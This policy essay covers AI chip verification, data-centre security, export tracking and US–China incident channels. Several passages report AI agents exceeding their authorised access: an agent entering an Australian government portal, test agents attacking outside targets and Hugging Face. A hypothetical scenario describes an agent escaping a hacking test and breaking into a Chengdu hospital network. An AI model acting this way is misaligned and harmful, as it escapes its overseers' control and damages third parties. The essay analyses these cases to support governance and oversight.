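One prominent strategy depends on data centres staying vulnerable. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one country came close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, attack the data centres physically. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter every country from making a bid for dominance.

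SL5 would weaken the threat of sabotage. An isolated network is hard to hack, so rivals would lose the mildest form of sabotage and have to choose between a physical attack and doing nothing. It is also hard to spy on, so rivals might not know how far the project had got and might attack out of fear. The period before SL5 is ready could be especially dangerous, because a rival that expects to lose the ability to sabotage a project has a reason to act early.

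But protecting weights and protecting data centres are partly separate jobs. Encryption helps protect weights from theft, but it can't protect a data centre from a missile or a cut power line. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, so a supporter of MAIM could accept SL3 or even SL4 and object only to making data centres too secure for any state to sabotage. The two jobs still overlap, because many controls that prevent a spy from copying the weights also prevent a saboteur from changing them.

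MAIM has its own weaknesses. Countries can see a missile launch, but they may disagree about whether a training run has brought a rival close enough to dominance to justify an attack. A data centre that a rival state can hack may also be vulnerable to well-equipped criminals or to the AI agents running inside it. Anyone worried mostly about those threats has good reason to want SL5, even if it weakens deterrence.

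SL3 and SL4 would already be a large improvement, and people can support them without settling this dispute. The dispute will matter more as SL5 becomes possible. A country could reduce the danger by letting rivals check what its data centres are computing before it makes them impossible to spy on, provided both sides trusted the checks.

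## Tools for checking what others do with their computing power

Rivals who want to check each other's AI work need something they can find and count. AI chips are better for this than model weights, which are easy to hide, or electricity, which everybody uses. A frontier developer needs thousands of chips for months at a time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) concludes that inspectors can account for compute less intrusively than for other inputs to AI.

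*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and that only three companies make the fast memory AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments that monitored those few companies could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. If tracking failed, they could stop production.

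Verification means checking, without relying on trust, that another party keeps to a rule. For rules on large-scale AI, an inspector has to answer three questions:

- Where are the chips that the other side has declared?
- What are those chips running?
- Does the other side have chips that it hasn't declared?

Inspectors can locate declared chips mostly by checking records and visiting sites. Finding out what the chips run is harder, because a chip training a medical model looks the same from outside as one training a hacking model. A developer could lie about what it ran, leave some of the work out of its declaration, or declare a forbidden run and hope nobody notices that it is forbidden.

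Cheaters will choose whichever route is least likely to expose them. If inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of noticing forbidden work in a declared data centre but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret one, a sensible cheater will build a secret one, and the system as a whole will have only a 20 per cent chance of catching them.

### Training records that inspectors can rerun

Much of the later work builds on a design by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Shavit compared the problem to nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to find out how a country uses them. Shavit's design does something similar for chips:

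1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the weights from along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their snapshots. The developer has to produce a transcript that explains each one.
4. The two sides rerun part of the training in a secure way and see whether it leads to the snapshot. If it does, the transcript is probably true, and the inspectors can check it against the rules.
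5. Countries that produce chips keep track of them, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors can work with hashes, so the developer doesn't have to reveal the model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

Shavit presented the design as an outline with open problems, and some of its limits were already clear. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the design needs. The design also can't control a finished model, because once somebody has trained one in secret, others can copy the weights undetected and run them on consumer hardware.

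### How many reruns are enough

Inspectors can rerun a random sample of a developer's training instead of all of it. Suppose the developer's records divide the training into segments, and 1 per cent of the segments hide forbidden work. If the inspectors judge each sampled segment correctly, their chance of catching at least one forbidden segment in *n* checks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 100 checks and 95 per cent for 300.

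The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of segments that are forbidden, and hardly at all on the total number of segments. Smaller shares take more checks, and if 0.1 per cent of segments are forbidden, inspectors need about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Small shares can still matter, because one per cent of a run of 10²⁶ calculations is 10²⁴, the size above which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban whole training runs.

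Three things can make this calculation wrong. The simplest is undeclared chips. If the forbidden work ran on chips that appear in no record, inspectors will never sample any of it, however many segments they check.

Developers can also forge records. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems because nobody yet has reliable tests for code and data designed to fool a partial rerun. If nine out of ten forbidden segments had forged records good enough to pass, 300 checks would catch the developer only 26 per cent of the time.

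The third problem affects honest developers too. Chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, because they round numbers and don't always add them in the same order. These differences grow over many steps, so an honest rerun may not match the record exactly. Suppose 1 per cent of honest segments fail to match. In 300 checks, an honest developer would have about three failures, while one that hides forbidden work in 1 per cent of its segments would have about six. If inspectors accuse a developer only after seven failures, they wrongly accuse about 3 per cent of honest developers and catch about 39 per cent of developers like the second one.

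Inspectors could rerun each failed segment a second time, which would clear nearly all the honestly reported ones if the mismatches were pure chance. This wouldn't help if the mismatches had a lasting cause, such as a different type of chip. Baker and colleagues outline ways to make AI calculations repeatable, so this problem looks more solvable than forgery, where the other side is trying to defeat the check.

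### Watching a declared data centre

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, since any one method may fail. A full version of each layer could check compliance on its own. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached from outside, and three rely on people.

The features inside chips give the most detail. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which can then keep a signed log of what the chip does. Confidential computing, which also helps protect weights, lets an inspector test a secret model without seeing the model or showing the developer the test. It releases only a short result, such as "pass". AISI has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. But Baker and colleagues think determined attackers could hack the existing versions of these features,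 and a government may not trust features designed by a company from a rival country.

Outside devices avoid part of that problem because engineers can add some of them to chips already in use. A network tap copies the data that chips send each other, so that a trusted computer can compare it with the declared work. Sensors can measure power use, so if a data centre's declared work needs six megawatts and it draws nine, the operator has to explain the other three. Small violations could still fall within the margin of error and go undetected.

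*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world, instead of monitoring each chip or server, so there are far fewer places to guard. Inspectors would still need reruns or other tests to find out whether the data centre's work was allowed.

Human inspection needs the least new technology of these tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site visits as usable now, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. The same survey quotes an assessment that such audits are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

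Nuclear inspection is the usual model. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) one by one. Counting and tracking should carry over well, since chips, like uranium, are physical objects that a few facilities produce. Environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect particles left by work with uranium, has no obvious equivalent, because a training run leaves nothing behind once somebody has wiped the disks.

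### Finding chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten think verification is most likely to fail because of hidden chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the sites it has identified hold only 15 per cent of the total. Investigators could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million, but roughly a million would still be unaccounted for.

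Large data centres can be found in satellite images by their cooling equipment. Researchers often measure a site's size in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about ten megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above ten megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

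These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could run a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be hard to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the more unusual option of putting chips on the seabed, including whether heat, sound or cameras could reveal them.

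How much a hidden site matters depends on how much computation an agreement allows in a training run. If each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 10,000 of them reach 10²⁴ calculations in about three days but need about eight years to reach 10²⁷. Published proposals for banning large training runs set their limits at various points between those two numbers. An agreement with a limit of 10²⁷ could survive the discovery that a rival had 10,000 secret chips, but the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues, which has a limit of 10²⁴, could not. Their halt would also require monitoring any cluster with more than 16 H100s, and clusters that small are far too small for a satellite to find.

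A strict halt depends on knowing where chips went after they left the factory. If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search only for the ones that already existed when the agreement began. Every year without tracking makes that search harder.

People may reveal what satellites miss. Whistleblower programmes and interviews help answer all three of an inspector's questions, and intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent. These methods are more likely to succeed when more people know the secret. If each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 people has an 87 per cent chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 people has an 18 per cent chance. As AI agents do more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people, so these methods may become less effective just as they become most important.

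*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that the owners of small secret sites would also want to use the large monitored clusters, because most of the world's compute would be there. Inspectors could look for forbidden research in what the owners run on those clusters.

Baker and colleagues don't expect verification to hold back a particular ability indefinitely, because better chips and methods keep reducing the hardware needed for it. They see the purpose of verification as monitoring the frontier, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

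### Location checks on exported chips

The tool closest to wide use is a location check, which would show that a chip has left the country where it is supposed to be. It would mainly help enforce American export law rather than treaties. That law restricts which chips companies may sell to China, and smugglers get around it by sending chips through other countries.

The usual way to check a chip's location is to have a trusted server send it a signal and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen couldn't pass for one in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a signal from a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back. A slow network can only make a chip look farther away than it is. To cheat,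 someone would have to copy the chip's secret key to a machine in Singapore and have that machine reply.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have shown that location verification works on H100s. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that the method is precise to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in but not the building, and the method doesn't show what the chip is running.

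The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to check where exported AI chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported.

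That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, a chip makers' group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

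Trade associations also wanted proof that the technology works at global scale before any law requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a Catch-22 because nobody can prove that without deploying the technology. The campaigners are more convincing on basic feasibility, but a prototype doesn't show how often a system covering millions of chips would raise false alarms.

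Nvidia has since taken a step towards tracking. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses signal delay and data from the servers to judge whether chips are where they should be, and already covers more than 100,000 of them (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026), about half a per cent of the chips in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. A smuggler is unlikely to run the software voluntarily, so its main use may be to show which customers have stopped reporting.

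Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, once said "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion", which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* disputed. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Shortly before the hearing, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the Chip Security Act's supporters needed, agreed to attach it and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but as of 4 December it had not.

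The law may still turn out weak. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. Laiba Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence. This is a fair objection to audits, but it applies much less to signal checks, which the department could run every hour.

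### What is ready and what is not

| Tool | What it can show | State at the end of 2026 | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Where declared chips are, and some of what they do | Usable now | Inspectors and permission to enter |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any kind of violation | Usable now, with uncertain results | Legal protection and rewards |
| Location checks | Which country a chip is in | Working prototypes, and limited use by Nvidia | Up to a year under the Chip Security Act |
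| Network taps and power sensors | Whether declared work matches what chips do | Designs and early research | One to two years for monitoring equipment, by the estimate in *Introducing Plan A* |
| Reruns of training | Whether training records are true | Research | Defences against forgery, and results that match |
| Security features inside chips | In detail, what chips run | On sale, but probably hackable | New chip designs, then years of replacing old chips |

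The dates are rough and refer to working equipment, which is easier to build than equipment a hostile state can't defeat. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until engineers have built much better versions and tested them by attacking them. For now, an agreement would have to rely mostly on inspectors, informants and spies.

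Some of the missing work is cheap compared with a data centre. Whistleblower rewards, for example, need only a law. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

### Surveillance, back doors and control over users

Critics worry that these tools could have harmful side effects. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that compulsory location checks would create new weaknesses in American chips that attackers could use against the systems running on them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that delay-based checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance.

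Both have a point. A timed reply reveals roughly where a chip is and nothing about its user, so it makes a poor spying tool. But attackers can probe any code that answers outside signals, and the danger depends on how well engineers write and test that code.

Buyers may not believe in such limits. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues". It claimed that the company's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). If compulsory tracking makes Chinese buyers and others switch to Chinese chips, the US government will know less about where the world's compute is.

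The worry about remote shutdown has some basis in American lawmakers' plans. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he would propose rules to stop a chip from starting up without a proper licence. He now plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate. Whoever issues the licence could switch off a hospital's or a foreign government's computers, whereas a location check only reports a violation. Baker and colleagues advise caution with tools that enforce rules as well as check compliance, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

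Monitoring what chips run can also threaten privacy. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers enforcing limits on research by running automatic classifiers on everything people ask AI models and everything the models answer. Even if no person read the conversations, a government could later change what the classifiers look for. Shavit called policing personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds", and Baker and colleagues limit their system to activities that use thousands of chips. These limits will be harder to keep if dangerous training comes to need only a few hundred chips, a problem supporters of a long halt would face first. Inspectors would then have reason to monitor universities and small companies.

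### One set of tools for several plans

Verification seems a robust goal because checking compliance with very different rules takes much the same evidence. A government might want to cap training compute, require safety tests or check that a rival shares its best model as promised. Baker and colleagues argue that most of the work in each case is finding out which models, data and code somebody used, and that inspectors can then run whatever test the rule requires.

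The same evidence is useful inside one country, where a regulator could use it to check that the model a company sells is the one that government testers examined. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, which also covers proving that developers carried out safety tests properly.

The three plans need different tools. A halt needs nearly all of them, above all a way to find small hidden sites. A balance among many actors depends mostly on knowing what large declared data centres are running, and can tolerate some secret chips. Location checks may be enough for a coalition that wants to stay ahead.

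Location checks also give information to only one side. Fleet Intelligence can help Washington find smuggled chips, but it doesn't show Beijing what American laboratories are training. Funding export enforcement may therefore bring a government no closer to an agreement with China, and could make an agreement less likely if Chinese officials come to see every verification device as an American spying tool. Devices with published designs that both sides can take apart would be a more robust goal.

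### Should the work come before an agreement?

There are reasonable objections to building this equipment before any government has agreed to allow it. Designers don't know what rules it will have to check. Chips change every year or two, so devices built now may not fit future data centres. Publishing designs early also gives cheats more time to study them, and politicians could fund research instead of negotiating.

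*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, takes the opposite view. It finds workable ways to verify several possible agreements, even under pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. One exception is detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, which would face severe political obstacles. The report concludes that research now can make later agreements more likely by reducing their cost and the security risks of letting inspectors in.

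The strongest reason to start building the equipment early is timing. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to unusually fast international cooperation. If an AI disaster opened a window of about a year in which the United States and China would sign an agreement, and the equipment took two years to build, work that began after the disaster would finish too late. Most rules need the same evidence, which weakens the sceptic's objection that the rules are still unknown. Early testing would also expose flaws before anyone relied on the equipment.

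A chip registry is worth starting early because the stock of untraced chips keeps growing. The argument for starting early is weaker for devices that can shut chips down, because a government could misuse them long before any treaty limited their use.

### Europe as a neutral supplier

The Centre for Future Generations wants Europe to make the equipment for these checks, acting as a broker between the United States and China. Europe has some of the necessary industry, since ASML supplies machines that advanced chip factories depend on.

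China may doubt that Europe is neutral. One of the bills that Congress plans to attach to the defence bill would make ASML ask for American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. If Washington can do that to Europe's most important technology company, Chinese officials will wonder what it could require of a European maker of monitoring devices. American officials may have doubts too, particularly if Europe builds a large AI industry and could benefit from learning secrets in the data centres it helps to inspect.

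Both sides would depend less on Europe's neutrality if Europe let them examine the devices it supplies. Each government could pick devices at random from every batch and take them apart before engineers installed the rest. A country with no record of building such devices could still win customers this way, but only after years of practice. The Centre for Future Generations lists the project under long-term positioning rather than immediate action. That is hard to justify, because the equipment will take a long time to develop and governments might want it suddenly.

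## Trusted channels between rival governments and laboratories

Monitoring equipment is of little use until rival governments negotiate an agreement to install it. Governments also need a quick way to ask a rival about something alarming, such as an AI agent breaking into a power company. Many strategists therefore want officials, companies and scientists in rival countries to open lines of communication before a crisis.

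Diplomats classify talks by who takes part:

- Track 1 talks are between officials. Only officials can commit a government, but they mostly repeat positions their superiors have approved, and leaders can cancel the meetings to show displeasure.
- Track 2 talks are between outside experts, such as academics and retired officials. They can try out ideas that nobody will mistake for policy, but the ideas go nowhere unless somebody in office hears about them.
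- Track 1.5 talks bring officials and outside experts together. The officials usually attend in a personal capacity, so they can react to a proposal without committing anyone to it.

In one track 2 dialogue, experts from the Brookings Institution (an American think tank) and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing discussed AI and national security for five years, meeting in neutral countries. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes these meetings.

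### How talking could lower risk

The simplest use of a channel is to warn the other side about an accident. Tsinghua CISS points out that a government could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation, because the major powers deeply distrust each other.

Talks could also correct false beliefs about a rival's progress. A government that thinks its rival is months from a decisive breakthrough has a reason to cut safety work, or even to sabotage the rival's data centres. Former American officials made a more self-interested case in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, telling Chow (2026) that talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and weaknesses.

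But accurate information doesn't always calm rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) modelled teams that can skimp on safety to win a race, and found that the danger rose as the teams learned more about each other's abilities. A team has a strong reason to cut corners when it knows it is level with a rival, though it can be careful if it knows it is far ahead.

Negotiators also have to agree on terms and tests. If one government counts any unauthorised access as an "incident" and the other counts only deaths, the first will send many alerts and the second almost none. McGlynn, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries in their original languages, and found areas of strong and moderate overlap that negotiators could build on.

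Finally, regular meetings prepare people to negotiate quickly. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Routine meetings give governments a chance to discover such problems before an emergency.

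### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, American staff needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Eight months later, the two governments agreed to connect Washington and Moscow directly. They chose teleprinters over telephones so that each side would have a written text and time to translate it.

The line proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to investigate. Soviet commanders who saw the planes leave their carrier might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

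The hotline did nothing to slow the arms race, and the Soviet stockpile grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and the mid-1980s. It also didn't make leaders honest. When President Carter used it in December 1979 to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. A hotline is useful when neither side wants a war and one is about to misread the other, but it can do little about a conflict that both sides already understand.

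### Official US–China talks in 2026

According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans called the Geneva talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But no second round followed for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found this remarkable given how fast AI was developing.

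Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Officials held the first session in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

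The two governments use different names for the subject. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese State Council announced one for "AI incidents". The difference is probably harmless, but an American official could argue that a minor system doesn't count as super intelligence and so required no warning.

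Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command of them, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, a week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

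Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control but mentions no agreement about military operations. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Chinese government believes it has promised anything. The two governments' accounts also differed in 2023, when the White House announced that the two countries' leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI, while China's report was more guarded, as Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* describes.

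Disputes over other issues could also disrupt the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think these restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal will test the thaw in relations. Because the first AI session was part of the trade negotiations, a tariff dispute could easily stop the next one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

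### A standing dialogue about incidents

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent forum that would depend less on summits. The forum would draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed dangerous encounters at sea and in the air since 1998. They argue that such talks last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from them.

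The maritime talks have lasted, but China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they didn't resume until 2024. They also did little to speed up communication in the best-known emergency. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to get a senior Chinese official to answer the phone.

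Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends running the channel through civilian agencies because political shocks may disrupt military contacts more easily. The events of 2022 only partly support this advice, since China suspended talks on climate and drug trafficking at the same time as military talks. Logogram concedes that no US–China channel is immune to such shocks. Its proposal also leaves clearly hostile attacks by a state to other mechanisms, which should make it easier for officials to admit to an accident.

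Either design needs somebody to answer the call. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American departments and offices with some role in frontier AI, none of which is clearly responsible for model testing or diplomacy about AI risk, and finds a similar problem in China. Each government could start by naming one office, staffing it day and night, and practising using the channel, as operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline did by sending test messages every hour.

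### Scientists, institutes and companies

The best-known track 2 effort on extreme risks is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including copying or improving themselves without human approval and carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own. They later called for work on verification and emergency planning. The statements show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on specific dangers, and negotiators could use them as a first draft. But the scientists can't enforce the red lines, and neither China nor the United States has adopted them as law.

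Government testers also have a channel, though it doesn't include China, the most important rival. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Their first joint test, of an open-weight model made by Meta, found that small differences in method could change the results, so two governments that disagree about whether a model is dangerous will need to know whether they ran the same test. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages. China has a rough counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. IAPS thinks that how the association handles domestic obstacles and geopolitical tension will shape discussion of frontier risks inside and outside China.

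American companies exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, but no Chinese laboratory is a member. Since March 2025 the members have had an agreement on sharing safety information, such as new ways around a model's safeguards. American law limits their cooperation by forbidding competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling a competitor about a security flaw is fairly safe legally, but if the companies agreed to hold back their next models for two months while everyone fixed the flaw, a court might treat that as a cartel, however good their reasons. They would therefore probably need a government's permission to slow down together.

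### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a broader agreement, the planned Manchester Compact, which would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in what AI systems do, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned on 30 November that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" and put human control of AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

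The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Any compact the United States will sign may therefore contain little beyond general principles. Incident reporting has the best chance of becoming practical, because the United States has already agreed to the idea with China.

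Timing is another weakness, because the leaders will not meet until 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026), and several generations of models may appear before then. Governments also already have places to talk. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists a G7 summit with AI executives, a UN meeting of all 193 member states and other large gatherings within about six weeks. The Compact would add most if it gave each country a named office to contact and a common form for reporting incidents.

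### When an agent breaks into another country's systems

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. Australia is an American ally, so nobody was likely to consider the intrusion an act of war. If the portal had belonged to a rival government, that government might have.

Suppose an American company is testing a new model's hacking ability when one agent escapes and breaks into the network of a hospital group in Chengdu. Chinese engineers see a skilful intruder working from rented American servers. It demands no ransom and gives no explanation, so they can't tell whether it is an American intelligence operation, a criminal using an American model, or a test that has gone wrong. Officials and engineers on each side would need answers to several questions within the first day.

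| Question | Who needs the answer | Who could give it | Existing channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the US government order this? | Chinese leaders | The White House | The new incident channel, once somebody staffs it; until then, embassies |
| Is the agent still running, and who can stop it? | Both governments and the hospitals | The American company | The company's public security contact |
| How did it get in, and what did it leave behind? | The hospitals | The American company | National computer emergency teams |
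| What has it damaged or copied? | The company and Washington | The hospitals | National computer emergency teams |
| Is China about to retaliate? | American leaders | Chinese leaders | Embassies and military crisis lines |

Laboratories have the most urgent information, but American and Chinese laboratories have no standing link to each other. A Chinese engineer who writes to an American company's public address may wait behind routine complaints. Scientists who know each other from track 2 meetings could pass on the name of somebody who will answer, though this is not reliable.

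The US government may also know less than the Chinese government. When AISI's test agents attacked outside targets in July 2026, staff didn't notice for three days. The company in the Chengdu case might be just as slow. Even after it noticed, state law might not require a report, just as California's didn't after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An American official who answered the phone on the first night could honestly say that nothing had happened, then appear to have lied by the weekend. Officials therefore can't share accurate information through an international channel until someone in their own country reports the incident to them.

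A US denial wouldn't reassure Beijing much. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 40 per cent chance that the attack is deliberate. They expect the United States to deny involvement every time if it is an accident, and 90 per cent of the time if it is deliberate. After a denial, their estimate should fall only to (0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6), or 37.5 per cent.

Evidence that is hard to fake would do much better. The company could stop the agent on request and send logs that match what the Chinese engineers see on their own network. If the Americans could provide such evidence after 90 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, the suspicion would fall to (0.4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9), or about 7 per cent. Officials should therefore agree in advance which records a company must keep and how quickly it must share them.

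But sharing the logs might reveal a previously unknown flaw in software that American hospitals might also use. The company would want to fix the flaw at home before telling a foreign government, while the Chinese hospitals would want to know at once.

The reverse case might be harder. If somebody in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack American hospitals, the developer would have no logs of the attack and no way to stop it. Chinese officials could truthfully say they knew nothing about it, and American officials would have little reason to believe them.

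### Is this goal robust?

These channels would help all three plans. A halt needs negotiators and agreed definitions. A coalition that stays ahead must avoid frightening its rival into an attack. A balance among many actors depends on the channels most, because every country has to live with rivals of similar strength. But critics make four objections, which apply more to broad talks about AI than to a narrow channel for incidents.

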